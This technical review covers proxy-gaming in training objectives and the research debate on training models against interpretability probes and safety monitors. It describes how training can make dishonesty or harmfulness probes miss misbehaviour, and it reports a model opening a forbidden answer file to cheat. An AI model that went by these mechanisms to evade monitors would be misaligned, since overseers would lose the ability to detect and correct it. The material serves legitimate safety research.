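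With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. The strong form appears when huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a top fraction of at least about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation over all options. At $\rho = 0.9$ that is about half of the options, and selecting the top 1% safely would require $\rho = 0.99995$. Hardly any of the correlations between an internal statistic and performance in the earlier sections reached 0.9, and gradient descent is far more selective than selecting the top 1%.

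### Gradient descent needs no intention

Suppose two weights affect the statistic, with $s = 0.1a + b$. Raising $a$ builds a useful feature, and raising $b$ adds noise. The gradient is $(0.1,\ 1)$, so a step of size $\eta$ raises $s$ by $0.01\eta$ through the useful feature and by $\eta$ through the noise. About 99% of the gain comes from noise because $s$ is ten times as sensitive to $b$ as to $a$. This requires no intent to deceive, since the gradient depends only on how the weights change $s$ and not on the property $s$ is meant to measure.

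Training on a proxy often improves the true objective at first, then makes it worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that learns from an imperfect reward. They represent each way the agent could behave as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a region with flat sides, and each reward increases at a constant rate in one direction.

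Suppose the true reward's direction is 60° away from the proxy's. Each unit of movement in the proxy's direction gains one unit of proxy reward and half a unit of true reward. Eventually the path hits a side of the region and has to continue along it. If the side turns the path another 60° away from the true reward's direction, each unit of movement gains half a unit of proxy reward but loses half a unit of true reward.

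Karwowski and colleagues tested many small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, varying the angle between the true and proxy rewards. Optimizing the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments, and this happened less often when the angle was small. Their proof assumes that rewards are linear in the agent's behaviour, but effective rank and entropy are not linear, so the geometry applies to auxiliary losses only as an analogy.

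### Filling empty dimensions

For example, a network might have ten-dimensional hidden states and a task that depends on the shape and colour of an object in an image. Two dimensions encode these with variance 1 each, and the other eight are constant, so the effective rank is $\exp(\ln 2) = 2$.

Now suppose the network fills the eight empty dimensions with uncorrelated details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the brightness of eight background pixels, each scaled to variance 1. The effective rank rises to $\exp(\ln 10) = 10$, the highest possible value, but the hidden states contain no more information that the task can use.

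With an effective-rank bonus of weight $\lambda$, this change lowers the loss by $8\lambda$. A classifier can ignore the new dimensions, so the task loss stays the same and the combined loss is lower with the filler for any positive $\lambda$. The filler also improves most of the other measures and losses. RankMe, the participation ratio and stable rank all rise from 2 to 10, IsoScore rises from 0.11 to 1, and both of VICReg's anti-collapse terms fall to zero. If the pixel values happen to be Gaussian, the filler also satisfies SIGReg.

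The filler dimensions can even increase prediction error when labels are scarce. Ordinary linear regression on $n$ examples with $p$ independent Gaussian inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected excess error of $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$. With 50 examples, that is $0.04\sigma^2$ for the two useful dimensions and $0.26\sigma^2$ for all ten, about six times as much.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives a realistic example of this filler. It considers networks that predict the next hidden state, using videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. If the noise is fixed within each video but differs between videos, the encoder can copy the noise, ignore the dot and predict without error. The noise varies enough between videos to satisfy VICReg's variance term, and its entries are independent, so the covariance term is zero too.

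That argument proves that a useless encoder can reach the minimum, but not that training favors one. *H-JEPA* (2026) extends the argument to what the objective favors, in a setting with SIGReg, and covers non-Gaussian noise. It uses the result to justify an extra loss that trains the model to predict the agent's action from the hidden states, because a static background doesn't reveal the action. In the maze experiments of *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), the background information came from a pretrained image encoder, and VICReg failed to remove it. After 50 epochs with VICReg, hidden states for the same position in front of different backgrounds were still separated along the strongest direction.

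A better measure can exclude some of the filler. *LiDAR* (2023) computes effective rank from a covariance that weighs differences between images against differences between altered views of the same image. In I-JEPA, an image network that predicts the hidden states of masked patches, ordinary rank rose early and then fell, and performance peaked far from the highest rank. LiDAR's measure rose steadily and followed performance more closely. In the ten-dimensional example, it would discount details that change from view to view, such as sensor noise, but would still fully count a background that stays the same in every view.

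### Perfect geometry, no content

*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the filler problem. Each input contains a fully recoverable text $C$, Gaussian noise $U$ that both views share, and further noise that differs between the views. An encoder that outputs only $U$ achieves perfect agreement between the views and an exactly isotropic Gaussian distribution, but its output contains no information about $C$.

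Santoso and colleagues also analyse a case in which the hidden states keep all their information and only the sizes of the variances change. Two independent features have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that add up to 2, and the target depends on them with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model that pays a penalty $\mu$ on the squares of its coefficients. Its excess error is

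$$R = \mu^2\left(\frac{\theta_1^2}{(\lambda_1+\mu)^2} + \frac{\theta_2^2}{(\lambda_2+\mu)^2}\right)$$

A feature with a small variance needs a large coefficient, which the penalty discourages, so targets that depend on weak directions have larger errors. For $\mu = 1$ the errors are:

| Variances | Effective rank | Target uses direction 1 only | Target uses direction 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.128 | 0.694 |
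| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.207 | 0.309 |

The same rise in effective rank makes one target harder to predict and the other easier. Starting from the uneven variances, raising the rank increases the error only if direction 1 accounts for more than 93% of the target's squared weights. With equal variances, both targets have an error of 0.25, which is the lowest worst-case error when the target isn't known in advance. The effect vanishes as $\mu$ goes to zero, so it matters mainly for predictors with a fixed, substantial penalty.

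Their experiments used encoders that turn misspelled or otherwise corrupted text into hidden states for the clean text. One encoder learned to match the clean text's hidden states, and another learned to predict its characters. Both training losses included a term that pushed the hidden states toward an isotropic Gaussian. The encoders had almost the same effective rank, 15.76 and 15.82. Given a corrupted text, the first encoder picked the right clean text out of 40,000 in 13.5% of cases, and the second did so in 98.8%. A speech synthesiser trained on the first encoder's hidden states had a word error rate of 99.2%, compared with 21.5% for the second.

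The two recipes differ in several losses and weights, and Santoso and colleagues trained each encoder only once. A more controlled comparison used reversible corruption, so that every input still determined its clean text. Retrieval was above 99.9% for encoders that predicted characters and below 1% for those that matched hidden states. Among the encoders that predicted characters, rank was also a poor predictor of exact reconstruction. Two had effective ranks of 4.8 and 83.6, yet they reconstructed the text exactly in 12.81% and 12.80% of cases.

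### Confidence as the reward

In all these cases, the statistic was added to another objective. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the statistic is the entire reward. The hope is that models tend to be more confident when they are right, so rewarding confidence might improve reasoning without an answer key.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Four of the rewards use the model's token probabilities directly, and the fifth, majority voting, uses agreement between several sampled answers.

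| Reward | What earns it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | giving the most common final answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | token distributions far from uniform | slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | low average entropy per token | repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | repetition |
| Probability | high product of all token probabilities | very short answers |

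With majority voting, accuracy on three competition benchmarks at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the true answers. Then accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell, while the reward kept rising.

The formulas explain the other two failures. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token. At 0.99 per token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a 100-token answer has 0.37, so the model learned to give short answers. An average can instead be lowered by adding nearly certain tokens. If 100 tokens of reasoning average 0.3 nats of entropy, 900 such tokens of repetition bring the average down to 0.03. He et al. expect that dividing the log-probability by length would reduce the bias toward short answers, but trajectory-level entropy is already divided by length, and training on it led to repetition.

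The slower decline under majority voting has a deeper cause. Each update raises the probability $p$ of the most common answer, up to at most

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. Suppose a wrong answer has 40% of the probability and the right one has 35%. At $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer could rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three iterations. He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same. Training therefore amplifies whatever the model already preferred. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three.

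They also tried to prevent the decline by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the strength of the term that limits how much the model changes. Nearly every setting still ended in decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Small training sets were an exception. With majority voting as the reward and 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. Repeated runs on 32 and 512 problems gave the same results. The model's output distribution also moved only about half as far from its starting point on 32 problems as on 512. He and colleagues suggest that on small sets the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In one run, nearly all the majority answers on the 32 problems were wrong, yet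 benchmark scores still improved. It is uncertain how far the exception extends, because they tested small sets with only one of the five rewards and for fewer steps than the 1,000 that the most stable setting survived on the full data.

The starting model matters too. A version of Qwen that had already trained on worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while a base Llama model collapsed by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, so the time to collapse may be a useful diagnostic.

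An independent experiment casts doubt on the early gains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, used three confidence rewards on several small models. Accuracy generally peaked at about 20 steps and could later drop below its starting level, though it kept rising in a model specialised in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B they counted right answers on 500 problems separately from answers in the required format:

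| Training steps | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 235 |

The table's last row has a small inconsistency, because right answers in the required format cannot outnumber all right answers. The entries in the source suggest that its totals for right and wrong answers are swapped at step 40. If so, the last figure should be 261, making the fall from 291 to 261. Either way, the gain of 28 in the first 20 steps came from formatting, while the number of right answers fell by two.

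Rewarding wrong answers seems to cause the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models by majority voting and saw the same rise and fall. Training became stable when they removed the problems on which the majority answer was wrong, but identifying those problems requires the correct answers, which these rewards were meant to replace.

### Safeguards

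A floor is safer than open-ended maximisation because its gradient is zero once the statistic reaches the floor. This limits how much filler training adds, but the network can still use filler to reach the floor. In the ten-dimensional example, two useful dimensions and four filled with pixel brightness satisfy a floor of 6. A floor works best at a level that healthy networks reach without it, so that it acts only when something has gone wrong.

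A small weight limits how much task performance training can sacrifice to improve the statistic. At the minimum of $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$, the task loss can exceed its lowest possible value by at most $\lambda$ times the improvement in $R$. With an effective-rank bonus of weight 0.01, for example, eight extra dimensions can raise the task loss by at most 0.08. But however small the weight, training can still improve $R$ by adding filler that leaves the task loss unchanged. The bound also covers only the loss on the training task, so it doesn't limit the harm to other uses of the hidden states.

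Early stopping has the best theoretical support. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training as soon as further progress on the proxy might lower the true reward. It prevented the drop in every experiment, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule needs an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. Nobody has such a limit for effective rank or entropy. In practice, an engineer would stop when accuracy on labelled problems begins to fall, and the peak Zhang and colleagues found at 20 steps suggests checking often.

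Tracking several measures, or keeping one out of training as a held-out diagnostic, helps only if the measures can fail separately. Those computed from the same spectrum mostly can't. For any set of centred hidden states with $d$ dimensions,

$$\text{stable rank} \le \text{participation ratio} \le \text{effective rank} \le \text{RankMe} \le d$$

If training raises stable rank to 9 out of 10, the other three measures must lie between 9 and 10 whatever the hidden states encode, so their agreement adds no evidence. Holding out stable rank can help when RankMe is high, because a low stable rank would show that the network still has one dominant direction. But no function of the eigenvalues can distinguish hidden states that encode shape and colour from hidden states that encode background pixels.

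Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show the same weakness in a diagnostic of text. They trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They also tracked how lawyerly the answers looked, using a score that played no part in training but depended almost entirely on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. The answers had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which left no room for the line with the verdict. Simply counting the answers that contained a verdict exposed the problem, since their share fell from 90% to 11%.

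A useful held-out diagnostic therefore needs information that the trained statistic lacks, such as labels, a different task or changed inputs. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, uses labels, but it too can become unreliable as a diagnostic once training targets it.

Task loss on new data is the most direct check, and it revealed which networks had regained their rank without regaining their performance. Santoso and colleagues show that a low loss can also prove that information is present. If a readout predicts each token of a text from the hidden states with an average loss of 0.01 nats, then the hidden states of a 100-token text lack at most 1 nat of information about it. A high loss, however, does not prove that information is missing. If hidden states store two unrelated tokens in swapped positions, they contain all the information about both, but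 a readout that looks at one position at a time predicts them no better than chance.

Task loss can also miss failures. The collapsed robot controllers in the first section still managed most familiar tasks but failed almost completely on altered ones, so the evaluation has to include the conditions that matter. Repeatedly using the same evaluation to choose between checkpoints also inflates the best score. On 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overestimate accuracy by about 4 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint once on a second set of questions removes this bias.

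Labels cost money, but even a modest number can help a lot. Wang and colleagues bought true answers for 20% of the problems, choosing those where a wrong majority answer would mislead training most, and dropped other problems that looked unreliable. The results were much closer to those of training with a full answer key than majority voting's were. Training still collapsed with most of the simpler selection methods they tried, including random choice.

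## Training a model on detectors that read its internal states

Gaming an effective-rank bonus wastes computation, and an engineer can detect the problem by testing the network on labelled examples. Gaming is more serious when the loss includes a safety monitor, such as a probe for dishonesty. Developers want such a probe because a dishonest answer can look just like an honest one. If training lowers the probe's score without making the model more honest, the low score hides the remaining dishonesty.

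### A score for every hidden state

Effective rank describes a whole set of hidden states and needs no labels. A probe scores each hidden state $h$ separately, and the score gets its meaning from labelled examples. A linear probe computes

$$z(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

To detect harmful text, for example, researchers run harmful and harmless texts through the model and choose $w$ and $b$ so that $z$ is positive for the harmful ones and negative for the harmless ones. They usually evaluate the probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

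Rotating all the hidden states together leaves effective rank unchanged but can ruin a probe, because $w$ does not rotate with them. Training can also lower every score at once, because the gradient of the score $z$ with respect to a hidden state is $w$ for every text. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and every hidden state shifts 3 units in the opposite direction. A harmful example that scored 2 now scores −1, and a harmless one that scored −2 now scores −5. The probe flags neither, although the model separates the two as clearly as before. The AUROC is also unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold of zero still works.

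### The argument for keeping internals out of training

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, "the most forbidden technique" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). His rule is that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tool that reveals the method.

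No current detector catches every internal form that misbehaviour can take. Training can therefore reduce a penalty based on a detector's score either by stopping the misbehaviour or by changing the model's hidden states so that the detector misses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2022. The penalty alone does not favour the first change over the second. Any misbehaviour that survives training is likely to be the kind the detector misses, so a clean result afterwards is weak evidence that the misbehaviour is gone. This matters because developers have few other ways to find misbehaviour that doesn't show in the model's output.

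In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the second change "circumvention", following Sharkey (2022). They avoid the more common term, "obfuscation", because it suggests an intent to conceal, which gradient descent does not have.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on training with imperfect signals of good behaviour, includes a numerical example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose 90% of a developer's training recipes produce misaligned models, which have aims the developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries recipes until a model passes, 9% of attempts produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that does, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss,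 and training can satisfy it without fixing the model, every model passes and the chance stays at 10%.

The example assumes that training can easily satisfy the test in the wrong way. Most of the dispute is about when that assumption holds.

### Replies to the argument

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, including the judgements of outputs that developers already train on. Whether internals need a stricter rule depends on facts that researchers had not yet established. Interpretability includes many tools, so if training ruins linear probes, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. Nanda adds that it is unsettled whether these tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test.

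Bronson Schoen objected in a comment that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but those who train on internals have nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expected companies to use any useful method until someone showed that it hid faults, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test whether a method hid faults.

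The damage may depend on how the score enters training. A developer can put the score in the loss and let the gradient pass through the probe into the hidden states, so that training can change them directly to lower the score. Or the developer can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes low-scoring answers more likely but supplies no gradient through the probe. Nanda was more worried about refitting the probe regularly during training than about keeping it frozen, because refitting might produce a model whose hidden states no probe can read. After training with a frozen probe, a developer could probably fit a new one. But Nanda expected regular refitting to change behaviour more effectively.

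The difficulty of learning the desired behaviour also matters, since gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If an honest solution is easy to learn, a probe only has to make the dishonest one less attractive. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises experiments by the safety organisation FAR in which training with accurate lie detectors made models mostly honest, while one setup with a weak detector left them lying over 85% of the time.

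Byrnes agrees that Mowshowitz's argument holds for language models, but not that it holds for every possible system. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward apparently depends on the content of its beliefs. Byrnes suggests that this works because the reward changes desires, which the brain stores and updates separately from beliefs, so the reward creates no direct pressure on beliefs to become unreadable. A later correction to the essay weakens this claim. If a deceptive plan that the detector misses arises by chance, the reward will still make it more frequent.

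### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, compared frozen probes with probes they refitted throughout training. They used probes as their only signal of which behaviour to change. For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B, neither of which reliably refused harmful requests. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

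At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest class. With $K$ probes reading the hidden state $h_t$ of each token in the set $\mathcal{T}$ of answer tokens, the loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\big)$$

The first term is a one-sided limit like the floors in earlier sections, except that it limits probe scores from above. With a single probe, a token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term, the KL anchor, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities $p_\theta$ have moved from those of the original model, $p_{\text{base}}$. The researchers computed it on ordinary, harmless exchanges, so it protected general ability without tying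 the model to its old answers to harmful requests. The weight $\beta$ was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

They mainly tested a single linear probe and a group of 16 nonlinear probes that flagged a token if any of them did. Frozen probes did not change during the model's training. To update the other probes, the researchers ran the same labelled texts through the current model after every training step and continued fitting the probes to the new hidden states.

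With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness, which a judge model scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The hidden states of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary, much as in the example with the 3-unit shift. Updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level. These probes turned by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the changing hidden states.

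The difference probably arises because refitting corrects for a shift shared by harmful and harmless text. The new probe picks up whatever still distinguishes the two, so training keeps acting on information that later layers use to write the answer. Fitting a completely new probe after each step gave similar results, so each probe did not need to build on the previous one.

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted fresh linear probes to the finished models. The table gives their AUROC on new examples from the same source as the probes' training texts:

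| Model trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| no probe | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| one linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Harmfulness and dishonesty remained almost as readable from the model's internal states as before. Newly fitted probes still worked after training against a frozen probe, as Nanda had guessed. Nanda's fear about regular refitting mostly did not come true in this experiment, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step.

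The honesty test was MASK, which pressures a model to contradict beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. With 100 prompts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gains are too large to be chance alone. But the researchers also used MASK scores to choose the checkpoint they reported, which inflates the results somewhat.

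The probes were much weaker monitors on MASK. A probe fitted to the labelled examples, which came from models that had been told to lie, had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model's MASK answers. After training, fresh probes reached 0.69 to 0.72. The training therefore improved a kind of honesty that the probes could barely measure, which makes it less likely that the gain came from fooling the probe. The low AUROC on MASK also means that the near-perfect AUROC in the table does not extend to lies told under pressure.

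### Answers that are harmless but odd

The probe loss specifies which hidden states to avoid, but not what a good answer looks like. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. Other answers moved to a harmless topic or appeared to comply without including anything usable. Many answers were garbled, especially those from Mistral.

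Garbled text is harmless, so it gets a good harmfulness score, and the KL anchor and general benchmarks cover only ordinary requests. None of these measures would show that the model had become bad at refusing requests. The honesty experiment did not have this problem. When asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, Qwen stayed on topic and said that the animal was real.

When the researchers ran a fresh probe over one of these harmless answers, a recipe, the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". The probe may therefore respond partly to dangerous subjects and not only to dangerous instructions. If so, penalizing its score could push a model to change the subject, as many of these answers did.

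### When the gradient passes through the probe

After training, a newly fitted probe may work even though the original no longer does. A developer who relies on the original needs to know whether it still works, particularly if fitting a new one requires new labelled data. Fel and colleagues therefore tested each trained model with the original probe, a new linear probe and a new nonlinear probe at the same layer, and then with probes at other layers. If all of these fail, a separate model can still judge the text, but this doesn't show what the trained model represents internally.

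They also separated two effects of a probe penalty. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $z_\theta(y)$ the probe's score for that answer. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, z_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the score a given answer gets. Suppose a model writes two answers equally often, a harmful one that scores 4 and a harmless one that scores 0, so the average score is 2. With only the first part, training can lower the average by making the harmful answer rarer. With the second part, training can also keep the harmful answer and alter the hidden states until that answer scores 0.

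Using the score purely as a reward removes the second part. Libon and colleagues' loss includes it, because their gradient passes through the probe.

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. The model had access to a file containing the target number but was told not to open it. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates. Subtracting a probe score from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly rose to between 0.96 and 0.98.

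Letting the gradient pass through the probe worked as well as the other methods for changing behaviour, but it left the original probe less useful for monitoring. By update 150, that probe's accuracy, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, had dropped from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. With the other methods, it was 0.87 to 0.90. New linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 with every method. These figures are averages over three runs per method.

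The task was favourable to the probe because the model could earn full reward without cheating. The prompt gave a range of numbers, and the target was always the lowest, so the model could notice this pattern instead, which is an easy alternative of the kind Nanda describes. If only cheating earned the reward, training would push the model much harder to evade the probe.

Fel and colleagues then repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment. For comparison, they took the average hidden state of harmful answers minus that of harmless ones, and used the projection onto this direction as a penalty in reinforcement learning. In the version shown here, a frozen copy of the original model computed the score. Each cell gives Mistral first and Llama second:

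| Training signal | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 98% / 98% |
| gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 98% / 90% |
| reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 80% / 86% |

The reward reduced harmfulness further and left the original probe almost intact, but the models refused more safe requests. Fel and colleagues considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of safe requests, which puts Mistral at the minimum.

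The two methods differ in more than the gradient, since one uses a fitted probe and the other a difference of averages. Two further tests isolate the gradient better. In one, the original kind of probe served only as a reward, and its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In the other, the researchers added the probe loss to a method with no direct gradient through the trained model's own hidden states, and the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.67 on Mistral (a drop of 0.15) and 0.74 on Llama (a drop of 0.10). Each setting had only one run, but the results agree in direction with those from Countdown.

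In these runs, the direct gradient did more damage than the reward, and it harmed more than the probe it passed through. The loss acted at layer 19, but original probes at other layers also lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, so keeping a probe from a different layer out of training would not have protected it. A commenter on Nanda's essay had predicted the opposite, that a reward would damage many probes while a direct gradient would mostly break the one it passed through.

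The drop in AUROC also shows that a shared shift cannot be the whole explanation, because such a shift would not change the order of the scores. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

Rotation alone doesn't explain the loss either. The direction between the harmful and harmless averages turned by up to 62 degrees when the gradient passed through the probe, but it also turned by about 50 degrees under the frozen-copy reward, where the original probe kept working. If the distance between the averages stays the same, a 50-degree turn leaves 64% of it along the old direction, and a 62-degree turn leaves 47%.

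The norms of hidden states also grew when the gradient passed through the probe. The training code excluded tokens from the loss if their hidden states had more than twice the usual norm. Some tokens eventually crossed that threshold, so a low loss no longer meant that the probe had given them low scores.

Preserving the monitor did not guarantee good behaviour. After much longer training on the frozen-copy reward, the model produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also receive low harmfulness scores.

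Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that aims to use interpretability to guide what models learn, so they have an interest in showing that such training can be safe. Their results for the direct gradient are less favourable to that aim than Libon and colleagues' results, which concern only newly fitted probes.

### Using a probe to choose examples

An earlier, smaller experiment also compared training directly on a probe's gradient with using the probe indirectly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a model with a billion parameters, to respond less toxically to toxic comments. In the indirect version, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The model was then trained to prefer the least toxic response using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for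 learning from such pairs. For comparison, another version used a separate text classifier to choose the pairs.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | Training probes' AUROC | Held-out probes' AUROC | New probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's rate was 23%. Training on the probe's choices left toxicity easier to detect than training on the classifier's choices, although the classifier never used the hidden states. So keeping internal states out of training does not automatically protect a monitor that reads them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's choices favors keeping the features the probe reads.

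The evidence for that explanation is weak. Each condition had one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three responses. If the AUROC figures use the same prompts, each depends on as few as 11 to 15 toxic examples. New probes also did worse than old held-out ones after classifier training, which is strange because the new ones had the advantage of being fitted to the finished model.

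In the direct version, the model learned to predict toxic comments while the loss penalised a frozen probe's score. Training on this data without the penalty raised the toxicity of the model's responses from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty lowered the final figure only to 35%. The training probes' AUROC dropped slightly, from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. New probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.957, about the same as without the penalty.

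This loss scored the model's hidden states while it read comments, not while it wrote responses. It therefore discouraged the model from representing toxicity in other people's text, though a model may need such representations to respond well.

### Penalising the use of a concept

Fel and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate a concept's presence from its influence. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model has to recognise harm. Instead of penalising a concept wherever it appears, a loss can penalise how much the output depends on it. Let $v$ be the concept's direction and $s(h)$ the output of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. One measure of dependence is

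$$\nu(h) = \big(\nabla_h s \cdot v\big)\,\big(h \cdot v\big)$$

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the concept, and the second is how much of the concept the hidden state contains. The loss includes a multiple of $\nu^2$.

They used it against sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. Preference training had made OLMo models more sycophantic, although a judge model labeled fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. The penalty kept sycophancy near its earlier level in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter model still got most of the training's gains on other benchmarks. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly.

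Because $\nu$ is a product, training can bring it to zero through either factor. The output can stop using the concept, or the hidden states can stop encoding it. Both happened in a bird classification experiment where every waterbird in the training images had a water background and every landbird had a land background. Penalizing only the first factor, at the last layer, stopped the model from relying on the background, but probes could still read it. Penalizing the product made even a new nonlinear probe fail, so the choice of formula determined whether a monitor could still read the background.

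### A concept that linear probes cannot read

In all the language-model experiments above, new linear probes recovered the concept. A small artificial network gave a different result, which supports Nanda's worry about regular refitting. Fel and colleagues removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature and recalculated the direction every $K$ steps during training.

When $K$ was 20 or more, the network rebuilt the feature in a new direction between updates, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the feature's variation. When $K$ was 10 or less, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806, and no network could exceed 0.652 without access to the feature.

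The network had combined the unwanted feature with others. For example, suppose the unwanted feature $x$ and a useful feature $c$ are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the hidden state is the pair $(c,\ xc)$. Both entries average zero whether $x$ is 1 or −1, so no linear probe can tell the two cases apart. Multiplying the entries gives $xc^2 = x$, so a nonlinear probe or a later layer can recover the feature exactly.

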